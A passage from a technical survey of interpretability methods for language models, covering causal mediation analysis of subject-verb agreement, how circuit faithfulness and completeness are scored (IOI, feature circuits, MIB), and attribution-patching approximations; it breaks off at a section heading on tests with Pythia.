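Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the strongest individual heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together. They call this surprising, because nothing guarantees the rule in a nonlinear model. (For all neurons together it is trivial, as the indirect effect is then the total effect and the direct effect is zero.)

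The rule needs one condition. Replacing the mediator's value M(a) with M(a') must change the metric by the same amount whichever prompt the model is reading:

m(a') − m(a', M(a)) = m(a, M(a')) − m(a)

The left side is the change on the edited prompt, and the right side is the change on the original one. Statisticians call this a no-interaction condition. To see why it is enough, split the total change into two steps:

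m(a') − m(a) = [m(a', M(a)) − m(a)] + [m(a') − m(a', M(a))]

Dividing the first bracket by m(a) gives Vig et al.'s direct effect. Under the condition, the second bracket equals m(a, M(a')) − m(a), and dividing this by m(a) gives the indirect effect.

They checked the condition by computing both sides for every head on every Winobias example. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0, and an R² of 0.78. The condition therefore holds well on average, with considerable scatter. Most heads barely affect the output, so both sides are near zero for them whatever the rest of the model does. The result for all heads at once is a more demanding check.

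### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson and colleagues replaced the gender edits with swap-number, which turns a singular subject into a plural one or the reverse. They used six sentence structures and sampled 300 prompts for each:

| Structure | Example, with the correct verb | Subject next to verb? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | Yes |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Yes |
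| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | No |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | No |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | No |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | No |

The metric counts a verb form as wrong if it disagrees with the original subject, so the "wrong" form becomes correct after the edit. The total effect combines the model's preferences on both prompts. If the model favours the right verb by 20 to 1 after the singular subject and by 50 to 1 after the plural, the total effect is 20 × 50 − 1 = 999.

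When subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the model's size. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. A noun between them, such as "cars" in "The mother behind the cars", lowered it. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, even though earlier studies found that they choose the right verb more often. A model chooses correctly whenever it gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, but the total effect depends on how much higher that probability is.

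To find where in the network subject-verb agreement takes place, Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each neuron separately and averaged the strongest 5% in every layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the top of the network. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They took this difference as evidence of two agreement mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words.

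The transformer's architecture offers another possible explanation. Vig and colleagues overwrote neurons at the position of the edited word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they overwrote neurons at the subject's position. In "The athlete", the subject is also the last word, so its top-layer neurons feed directly into the verb prediction. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb from the position of "gently", and information about "kids" can reach that position only through an attention head. Above the last layer where a head carries this information, the neurons at "kids" have no route to the output, so their effect must be zero. Two patterns would then appear even if the model handled number similarly in both cases.

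XLNet was the exception, with indirect effects that had a similar shape for all six structures and approached zero in the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that XLNet learned a single mechanism because it was trained on words in many different orders. The alternative reading would also fit XLNet, since it predicts a missing word from a position reserved for that word and never from the subject's position.

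Finlayson et al. also tested whether the same neurons matter for different syntactic structures. For each pair of structures, they calculated how many of the top 5% of neurons in a layer were shared, then compared these overlaps with a table of grammatical similarity based on features such as the distance between subject and verb. The overlaps matched the table best in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, where similar structures shared more neurons. Since this is the best match among many layers, it shows that one layer is organised this way, but not that the whole network is. In XLNet the overlaps were smaller and less orderly, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism.

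Finlayson and colleagues found no interpretable results for attention heads. Under swap-number, the effects of heads in GPT-2 small were positive for some structures and negative for others, and for most structures they summed to nearly zero. Finlayson and colleagues say these effects may be noise. The choice of mediator could also explain them. If they overwrote attention weights, as Vig and colleagues had, they would have missed any head that attends to the subject in both prompts and copies its grammatical number, because the weights of such a head hardly change when "athlete" becomes "athletes", even though its output does.

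Finlayson and colleagues overwrote one neuron at a time and left groups of neurons to future work. They ranked neurons by individual effect, so the experiment does not show how much of the agreement behaviour the top 5% would reproduce together. Their design is therefore not a precursor to tests of circuit faithfulness, unlike Vig and colleagues' search for a sufficient set of heads.

### Agreement in newer models

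Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Newer studies of grammar still use fairly small models with public weights, but they intervene on head outputs and sets of components, and they cover many more languages.

The most direct follow-up is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). They studied ordinary neurons in Pythia-1B, an open 16-layer model, rather than the sparse autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues used, and found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position build up the signal for number, a head in layer 13 carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight later neurons turn it into a choice of verb form. In this layout, late neurons at the subject's position have no effect once other words follow the subject.

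They score the circuit on "necessity" and "sufficiency". Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit. Sufficiency is the noising effect of the circuit divided by the total effect, so it uses the same kind of run as Vig and colleagues' experiment with sets of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda instead associate noising with necessity. Yao and colleagues chose not to measure faithfulness because they considered the complement hard to define.

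| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Across an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Subject next to verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, but it also carries most of the agreement signal in the other sentence structures. This is evidence against two wholly separate mechanisms, at least in this model. However, the scores are lowest when subject and verb are adjacent, and activations taken from those sentences work poorly when inserted into other structures. The circuit also fails when an adverb follows the rest of the prompt. Yao and colleagues selected the components partly by hand and do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism.

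The circuit can also change during training after accuracy has levelled off. Pythia-1B had learned agreement after 2% of its training, and its accuracy changed little from then on. Two heads in layer 15 carried the signal at first, but the head in layer 13 later carried more of it. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the leading heads also changed after agreement had stabilised.

Attention heads now look far more important than they did in 2021. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched the outputs of heads in models from five families and compared 29 languages. Within each model, many of the same heads restored the correct verb ending across languages that conjugate their verbs. The overlap was strongest when the metric compared the right ending with the wrong one, and weaker when it tracked only the right ending. English, which marks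 the present tense only in forms like "speaks", resembled the conjugating languages more closely when the prompt called for such a form. The prompts were explicit conjugation exercises, and the researchers kept only cases the model got right, so the same heads may not matter most in ordinary text.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained a procedure to find a single direction in the residual stream that controls the choice between singular and plural verbs. They then replaced the activation along that direction only, instead of patching whole heads. In four models, directions learned in one language also worked in others, and worked better between languages with similar grammar.

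A learned direction can fit the training sentences too closely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that such directions failed on new vocabulary and templates, while ordinary activation patching gave consistent results. They tested questions and relative clauses, not agreement. Boguraev and colleagues report that their own interventions mostly still worked with new output words.

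Kumon and Yanaka also found a link between agreement and other long-distance grammar. In Pythia-1B, they identified three heads that connect a word like "who" to the gap it fills later in the sentence. Amplifying those heads improved subject-verb agreement too, but only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore help the model track sentence structure in general, which it may use for agreement between separated words, among other things.

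Other kinds of agreement share components as well. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between correct and incorrect sentences. The units for agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns ("these books"), and between pronouns and the nouns they refer to overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%. They overlapped with units for other phenomena by 6% to 8%.

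This selection method is closer to probing than to mediation, because a unit can respond to an error without affecting the output. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the average drop ranged from under 1 point in one model to 21 in another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

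The newer work also challenges Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that plural verbs might be GPT-2's default, which they based on its stronger preference for the correct verb after plural subjects. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed "plural" features from plural subjects in Pythia-70M, and the model switched to singular verbs. Intervening on "singular" features was less effective, and two larger models gave similar results. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that the subject neurons in their circuit respond strongly to plural nouns, but hardly more to singular nouns than to words that are not nouns. These models seem to encode the plural and default to the singular. A strong plural signal could also explain why GPT-2's preference for the correct verb was stronger after plural subjects.

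## How is the faithfulness of a whole circuit defined?

Vig and colleagues' search found a few heads that could reproduce an effect, but it didn't score circuits proposed by someone else. To score a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues used this test in their study of GPT-2 small and called the property it measures faithfulness.

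### The IOI circuit

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

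A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that their 26 heads do roughly this:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
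| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little normally, but some take over if the name movers fail |

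To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside it. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Unlike IOI sentences, these prompts never repeat a name, so the averages contain no sign of a duplicate. They also averaged only over prompts with the same template, which preserves information about the sentence's grammar.

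If F is the average logit difference, their criterion is the gap

|F(full model) − F(circuit)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Later researchers have criticised this figure. Because the criterion is a distance, a circuit that did much better than the full model would also count as unfaithful.

The test covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running, so the 87% was measured with 26 heads and all the MLPs. They report that the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first is ablated.

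### From a gap to a ratio

A gap of 0.46 means little unless we know how large the gap could have been. Marks and colleagues therefore compare the circuit with a model in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

Here m(C) is the average metric when the experimenter mean-ablates every component outside C, m(full) is the metric for the intact model, and m(none) is the metric when every component is ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the same ratio with m(none) set to 0, the value for a model that favors neither name.

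The ratio can be rewritten in terms of the effects of two ablations:

- Ablating the complement lowers the metric by E(complement) = m(full) − m(C).
- Ablating everything lowers it by E(all) = m(full) − m(none).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives m(C) − m(none), the numerator of the ratio. Hence

faithfulness = (E(all) − E(complement)) / E(all) = 1 − E(complement) / E(all)

So a faithfulness score measures the circuit indirectly, through the damage done by removing everything else.

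### When the score is a mediation effect

Suppose the experimenter ablates by resampling, so that every replacement activation comes from a run on the counterfactual input a'. Write R for the complement. Then m(full) is Y(a) and m(C) is Y(a, R(a')). If the components together block every route from the prompt to the output, m(none) is Y(a'), and the score becomes

faithfulness = 1 − [Y(a) − Y(a, R(a'))] / [Y(a) − Y(a')]

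The faithfulness score is the noising effect of the complement (everything outside the circuit) divided by the total effect. If the complement is treated as the mediator, the numerator is the natural direct effect, so the score measures the share of the total effect that reaches the output without passing through the complement.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues likewise identify Wang and colleagues' gap with the noising effect of the complement. They repeated the IOI ablations with activations from individual three-name prompts. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. By the formula above, the circuit's faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68, or about 0.61. (The denominator here is the effect of ablating all heads, which is not quite the total effect, because the word embeddings still come from the clean prompt.)

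The algebra still holds with mean ablation, but no single counterfactual input produces all the mean activations, so E(complement) is not a noising effect and E(all) is not a total effect. Marks and colleagues choose components by their estimated effects under patching from a counterfactual prompt, but they score the resulting circuit with mean ablation, so the same is true of their own score.

Resampling fits the mediation framework better, but it can be an easier test. If the two prompts differ in one word, the complement keeps everything they have in common and can still help the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most weights forced to zero, reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation. The circuits found by patching were less complete and, in the researchers' view,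 unsatisfying.

Ablating the complement also differs from denoising the circuit. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising the last neuron alone restored the answer. If the circuit contains only that neuron, the faithfulness test ablates the attention head before it. The neuron then recomputes its output without receiving "Nobel", and the circuit scores 0. A faithful circuit therefore has to include the earlier steps too.

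### Scores above 1

In the "teacher" example, the metric was 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual prompt, so the total effect was 5. The table gives invented results for two circuits. The smaller circuit is the larger one minus a head that pushes the output towards "are" over "is".

| Circuit | m(C) | Effect of ablating the complement | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | 3 − (−2) = 5 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 |
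| Larger circuit | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 |
| Smaller circuit | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 |
| Full model | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving out the harmful head raises the score from 0.8 to 1.2, so the smaller circuit has a stronger preference for the right verb than the model it is supposed to explain. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that a score goes above 1 when the ablated components suppress the behaviour on balance.

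Such components are fairly common. The IOI circuit contains two negative name movers, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how language models close brackets in code. They found one attention head in CodeLlama-7b that ranked the right number of closing brackets first almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. This shows that a single component can outperform the full model, but it isn't a faithfulness score, because they read the answer from the head's output without ablating the rest of the model.

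Researchers differ on how to treat scores above 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy through language models, counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the two inputs, and it reports values over 100% without capping them. A circuit that scores 120% therefore passes, but if the aim is to explain what the model does, it is as far from the target as a circuit that scores 80%, which fails.

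### Completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, since ablating the other changes nothing, but an explanation that names only one omits half of the mechanism.

Their completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both are damaged in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

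|F(circuit without K) − F(full model without K)|

In the example, let K be the whole named circuit. Removing K leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still succeeds through the other circuit, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the scores were small. A greedy search for the worst case found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. By this stricter test the circuit is incomplete, and the researchers could not interpret most of the subsets responsible. (They also required minimality, meaning that each head must make a difference after some other set of heads has been ablated. Every head passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the logit difference.)

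Marks and colleagues use a simpler definition. They compute the faithfulness of the complement, which amounts to ablating the circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour survives:

completeness score = (m(complement) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none)) = 1 − E(circuit) / E(all)

The ideal value is 0, so a lower score means a more complete circuit. The numerator is Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score with K set to the whole circuit, so one ablation replaces the search over subsets. A circuit that fails the completeness test only for some smaller K can therefore still score well. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports E(circuit)/E(all), computed with activations from the counterfactual run, and calls it "necessity".

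Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain how faithfulness and completeness come apart. In their toy model, four inputs feed two gates, and the output is the sum of the gates:

output = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

Let each input be 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The full model gives 2 and the fully ablated model gives 0.

| Inputs in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Faithfulness | Output after ablating the circuit | Completeness score |
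| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping A₄ from the circuit doesn't reduce faithfulness, because A₃ keeps the OR gate on. But when the circuit is ablated in the full model, A₄ keeps that gate on and half of the output survives. Dropping A₂ instead makes the circuit unfaithful, because it can no longer turn on the AND gate, but leaves it complete, because ablating A₁ is enough to turn that gate off in the full model. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest perfectly faithful circuit needs only one connection into each OR gate, and the smallest perfectly complete circuit needs only one into each AND gate. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out backups.

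GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also tested a reduced circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it was more faithful. But when the researchers ablated whole groups of heads, the full model did much better than the reduced circuit.

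Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads separates the IOI backups from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings from single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while rankings that account for the effects of also ablating other heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

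A completeness score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 drop from ablating all 144 heads. The completeness score is 1 − 4.75/3.68, or about −0.29. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name.

### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

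Marks and colleagues applied both scores to agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. Their mediators were mostly sparse autoencoder features. They trained an autoencoder for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and used it to split each activation x into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of one feature, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept them as separate components, so the sum equals x exactly and the model's behaviour doesn't change until someone ablates a component.

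Marks and colleagues adapted Finlayson and colleagues' sentences into four sets: simple agreement, agreement within a relative clause, agreement across a relative clause, and agreement across a prepositional phrase. For each set, they estimated every component's indirect effect with an approximation based on integrated gradients, kept the components above a threshold, and scored the resulting circuit on new sentences. They then repeated the procedure with neurons instead of features.

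Fewer than 100 feature nodes (each a feature at one position in the sentence) explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In the test of completeness, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The error terms complicate the comparison. One error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. When they removed the residual stream errors from the circuits, performance dropped sharply and could no longer reach its former maximum, so part of the behaviour depends on components that nobody can interpret. Removing only the attention and MLP errors hurt performance less.

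The scores also cover only the part of the circuit from layer 2 onward, and the earlier layers are left intact. Early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contain words that were not in the sentences used to find the circuit, so Marks and colleagues saw no reason to expect early components to carry over. This is a sensible choice, but a score of 0.8 would then mean that the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour with the help of intact early layers.

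*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores circuits of MLP neurons while leaving all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, but its baseline is a model with all heads and MLP neurons ablated. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, because the attention heads and early layers would still be working.

Marks and colleagues examined how a circuit of 86 nodes handles subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote the matching verb. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one.

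The annotated 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. This is compatible with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance, because that finding summarises all four sentence types and a single type can score much lower. Some of the 86 nodes are also embedding features, which the score ignores because it starts at layer 2. The threshold was set high to keep the circuit small enough for people to label every node by hand, but a circuit that small did not account for most of the behaviour.

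### A practical test

Marks and colleagues also tested whether feature circuits are useful for changing a model. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

With their method, SHIFT, the researchers find the classifier's circuit, inspect each feature by hand, and ablate the features that look irrelevant to the task. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. In mediation terms, they cut the paths by which gender affects the answer, without using any examples of male nurses or female professors.

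The table shows percentage accuracy on a balanced test set. Accuracy on gender should be close to 50%. The last column shows accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier was least accurate.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
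| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The neuron version did worse than SHIFT, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by using the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for gender. This is good evidence that the features have the effects their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is faithful, because SHIFT can work even if the circuit misses much of the classifier's computation, as long as it includes the features that carry gender.

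### Are features needed for small circuits?

Using Marks and colleagues' agreement data and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 MLP neurons are enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of features from autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs. These results challenge the conclusion that neurons are a poor unit for circuits, which the earlier contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons had suggested.

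The difference comes partly from what counts as a neuron. An MLP layer first computes a long list of hidden activations, each passed separately through a nonlinear function. A matrix then mixes them into the shorter vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues treated the entries of vectors like this one as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

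Neurons also leave no error term, because they are part of the original model. But Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the scores give little evidence about which attention heads carry information about the subject's number to the verb. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Circuits can be smaller still in a model designed to use few neurons at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight MLP neurons per layer to be active at each word. They define faithfulness as the probability of the predicted word when all neurons outside the circuit are set to zero, divided by its normal probability. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat",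 and ablating those 11 left 20% of it. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached 95%, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a behaviour across many sentences.

### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

Most of these results depend on a threshold. A lower threshold admits more components, which usually raises faithfulness, so two methods for finding circuits can't be compared fairly if one produces larger circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore scores each method over a range of circuit sizes.

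The benchmark uses Marks and colleagues' ratio but replaces mean ablation with activations from a fixed counterfactual prompt, so the scores are based on mediation effects. Each method has to supply circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. To compare circuits built from different units, the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so one entry in a vector of 768 counts as 1/768 of those edges.

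Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges. The benchmark turns the ten values into two areas:

- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under f(k). Higher is better.
- **Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between f(k) and 1, or the integral of |1 − f(k)|. Lower is better, and 0 is ideal.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help with a task, and others want every component that affects it, including harmful ones. The measures can disagree, as in this invented example with only three sizes:

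| Method | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Method P's half-sized circuit outperforms the model because it leaves out harmful components, so P has the better CPR. Method Q's circuit matches the model's behaviour more closely, so Q has the better CMD. On the IOI task, leaving out the negative name movers would improve a circuit's CPR, but including them would improve its CMD if that brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's.

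Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges account for half of the total weight, and those with under 1% account for a hundredth. If a method's circuits score 0 at every size except the full model, its CMD is about 0.75, because the area under the straight line from f(0.5) = 0 to f(1) = 1 is 0.25. Mueller and colleagues' random circuits scored close to this, between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that reaches perfect faithfulness with 0.1% of the edges beats one that needs 1% by less than 0.01, but that tenfold difference in size could matter more than anything else in the score to someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

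## How are the effects estimated when a model has millions of components?

Ranking components for circuits of every size requires a score for every component in the model. Exact activation patching takes one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts, which is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But researchers often count each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Kramár and colleagues point out that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes per second, patching all of them would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

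Researchers therefore estimate most effects and measure only a few. The quantity they want is a component's contribution, which Kramár and colleagues define as

c(M) = | average of [Y(a | do(M = M(a'))) − Y(a)] |

The average runs over pairs of prompts. Their metric Y is the negative log probability of the correct next token.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in 2022 called attribution patching, or AtP. For one pair of prompts, treat the metric as a function of the component's activation alone, g(m) = Y(a, m). The exact effect is then g(M(a')) − g(M(a)). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve g with its tangent at the clean activation:

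g(M(a')) ≈ g(M(a)) + (M(a') − M(a)) · g′(M(a))

so the estimated effect is

(M(a') − M(a)) · g′(M(a))

If the activation is a vector, g′ is the gradient and the dot is a dot product. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations. One backward pass, as in training, gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation. These three passes are enough to estimate the effects of all the components, however many there are.

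Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates across many pairs of prompts, although their definition takes the absolute value after averaging. They accept this mismatch because it makes them less likely to miss a component whose positive and negative estimates cancel.

They then patch components to measure their effects exactly, starting with the highest estimates. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but they may never check a component whose effect is underestimated. They therefore concentrate on these false negatives and identify two causes.

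### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query vector at each position and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the first score minus the second.

Suppose that s is 8 on the clean prompt, that patching a key lowers it to 0, and that the metric is 10 times the weight. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, so the metric falls by about 5. But the curve is almost flat at s = 8, with a slope of 0.000335, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 10 × 0.000335 × 8, or about 0.03, which is less than 1% of the actual drop.

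Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the tangent approximation only for the steps after it. They calculate the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights. In the example, this gives 0.4997 × 10, or about 5.00, which is correct because the metric is linear in the attention weight.

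For queries, the correction combines the counterfactual queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as the model's normal attention calculation. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights for every later query, and the obvious calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so only the new weight on that key has to be calculated. The computation then grows only with the square of the length, and the whole correction takes less than two extra forward passes.

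### Cancelling effects

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. (Here the component is the cause and the later layers are the mediators, whereas in the earlier examples the prompt was the cause.) If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can be large relative to the total. For example, if a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimate is accurate for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

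The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This amounts to holding the layer at its clean output, so that it cannot pass on an indirect effect. For a model with L layers, GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. (It isn't L because one of the estimates, the one that drops the component's own layer, is always zero.)

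Suppose the neuron is in the first layer of a five-layer model and its indirect effect passes only through the third layer. Dropping the first layer gives an estimate of 0, dropping the third gives 10, and dropping any other layer gives 0.1. The combined estimate is 10.3/4, or about 2.6. That is too high, but it would rank the neuron high enough for someone to check it.

The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is mixed. Kramár and colleagues took the three neurons whose rank GradDrop improved most and divided each one's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so something else must have caused its error, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

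Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both remedies AtP\*.

### How large could a missed effect be?

Even AtP\* may miss something, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical test for the components that nobody has checked:

1. Pick a random subset of components, including each with probability p, and patch the whole subset at once.
2. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't.
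4. Find the smallest threshold θ for which a t-test rejects, for every unchecked component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

The test produces a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". It needs far fewer runs than exact patching because each run provides information about every component.

The test assumes additivity, which means the effect of patching a set is the sum of its members' individual effects. If pairs of components interact, the estimate in step 3 is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose a component has an effect of 1 and its interactions sum to −10, as can happen when many components are necessary for the same step of the computation. With p = 0.1, its expected estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the test could wrongly dismiss it. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each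 component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more runs.

### Tests on Pythia

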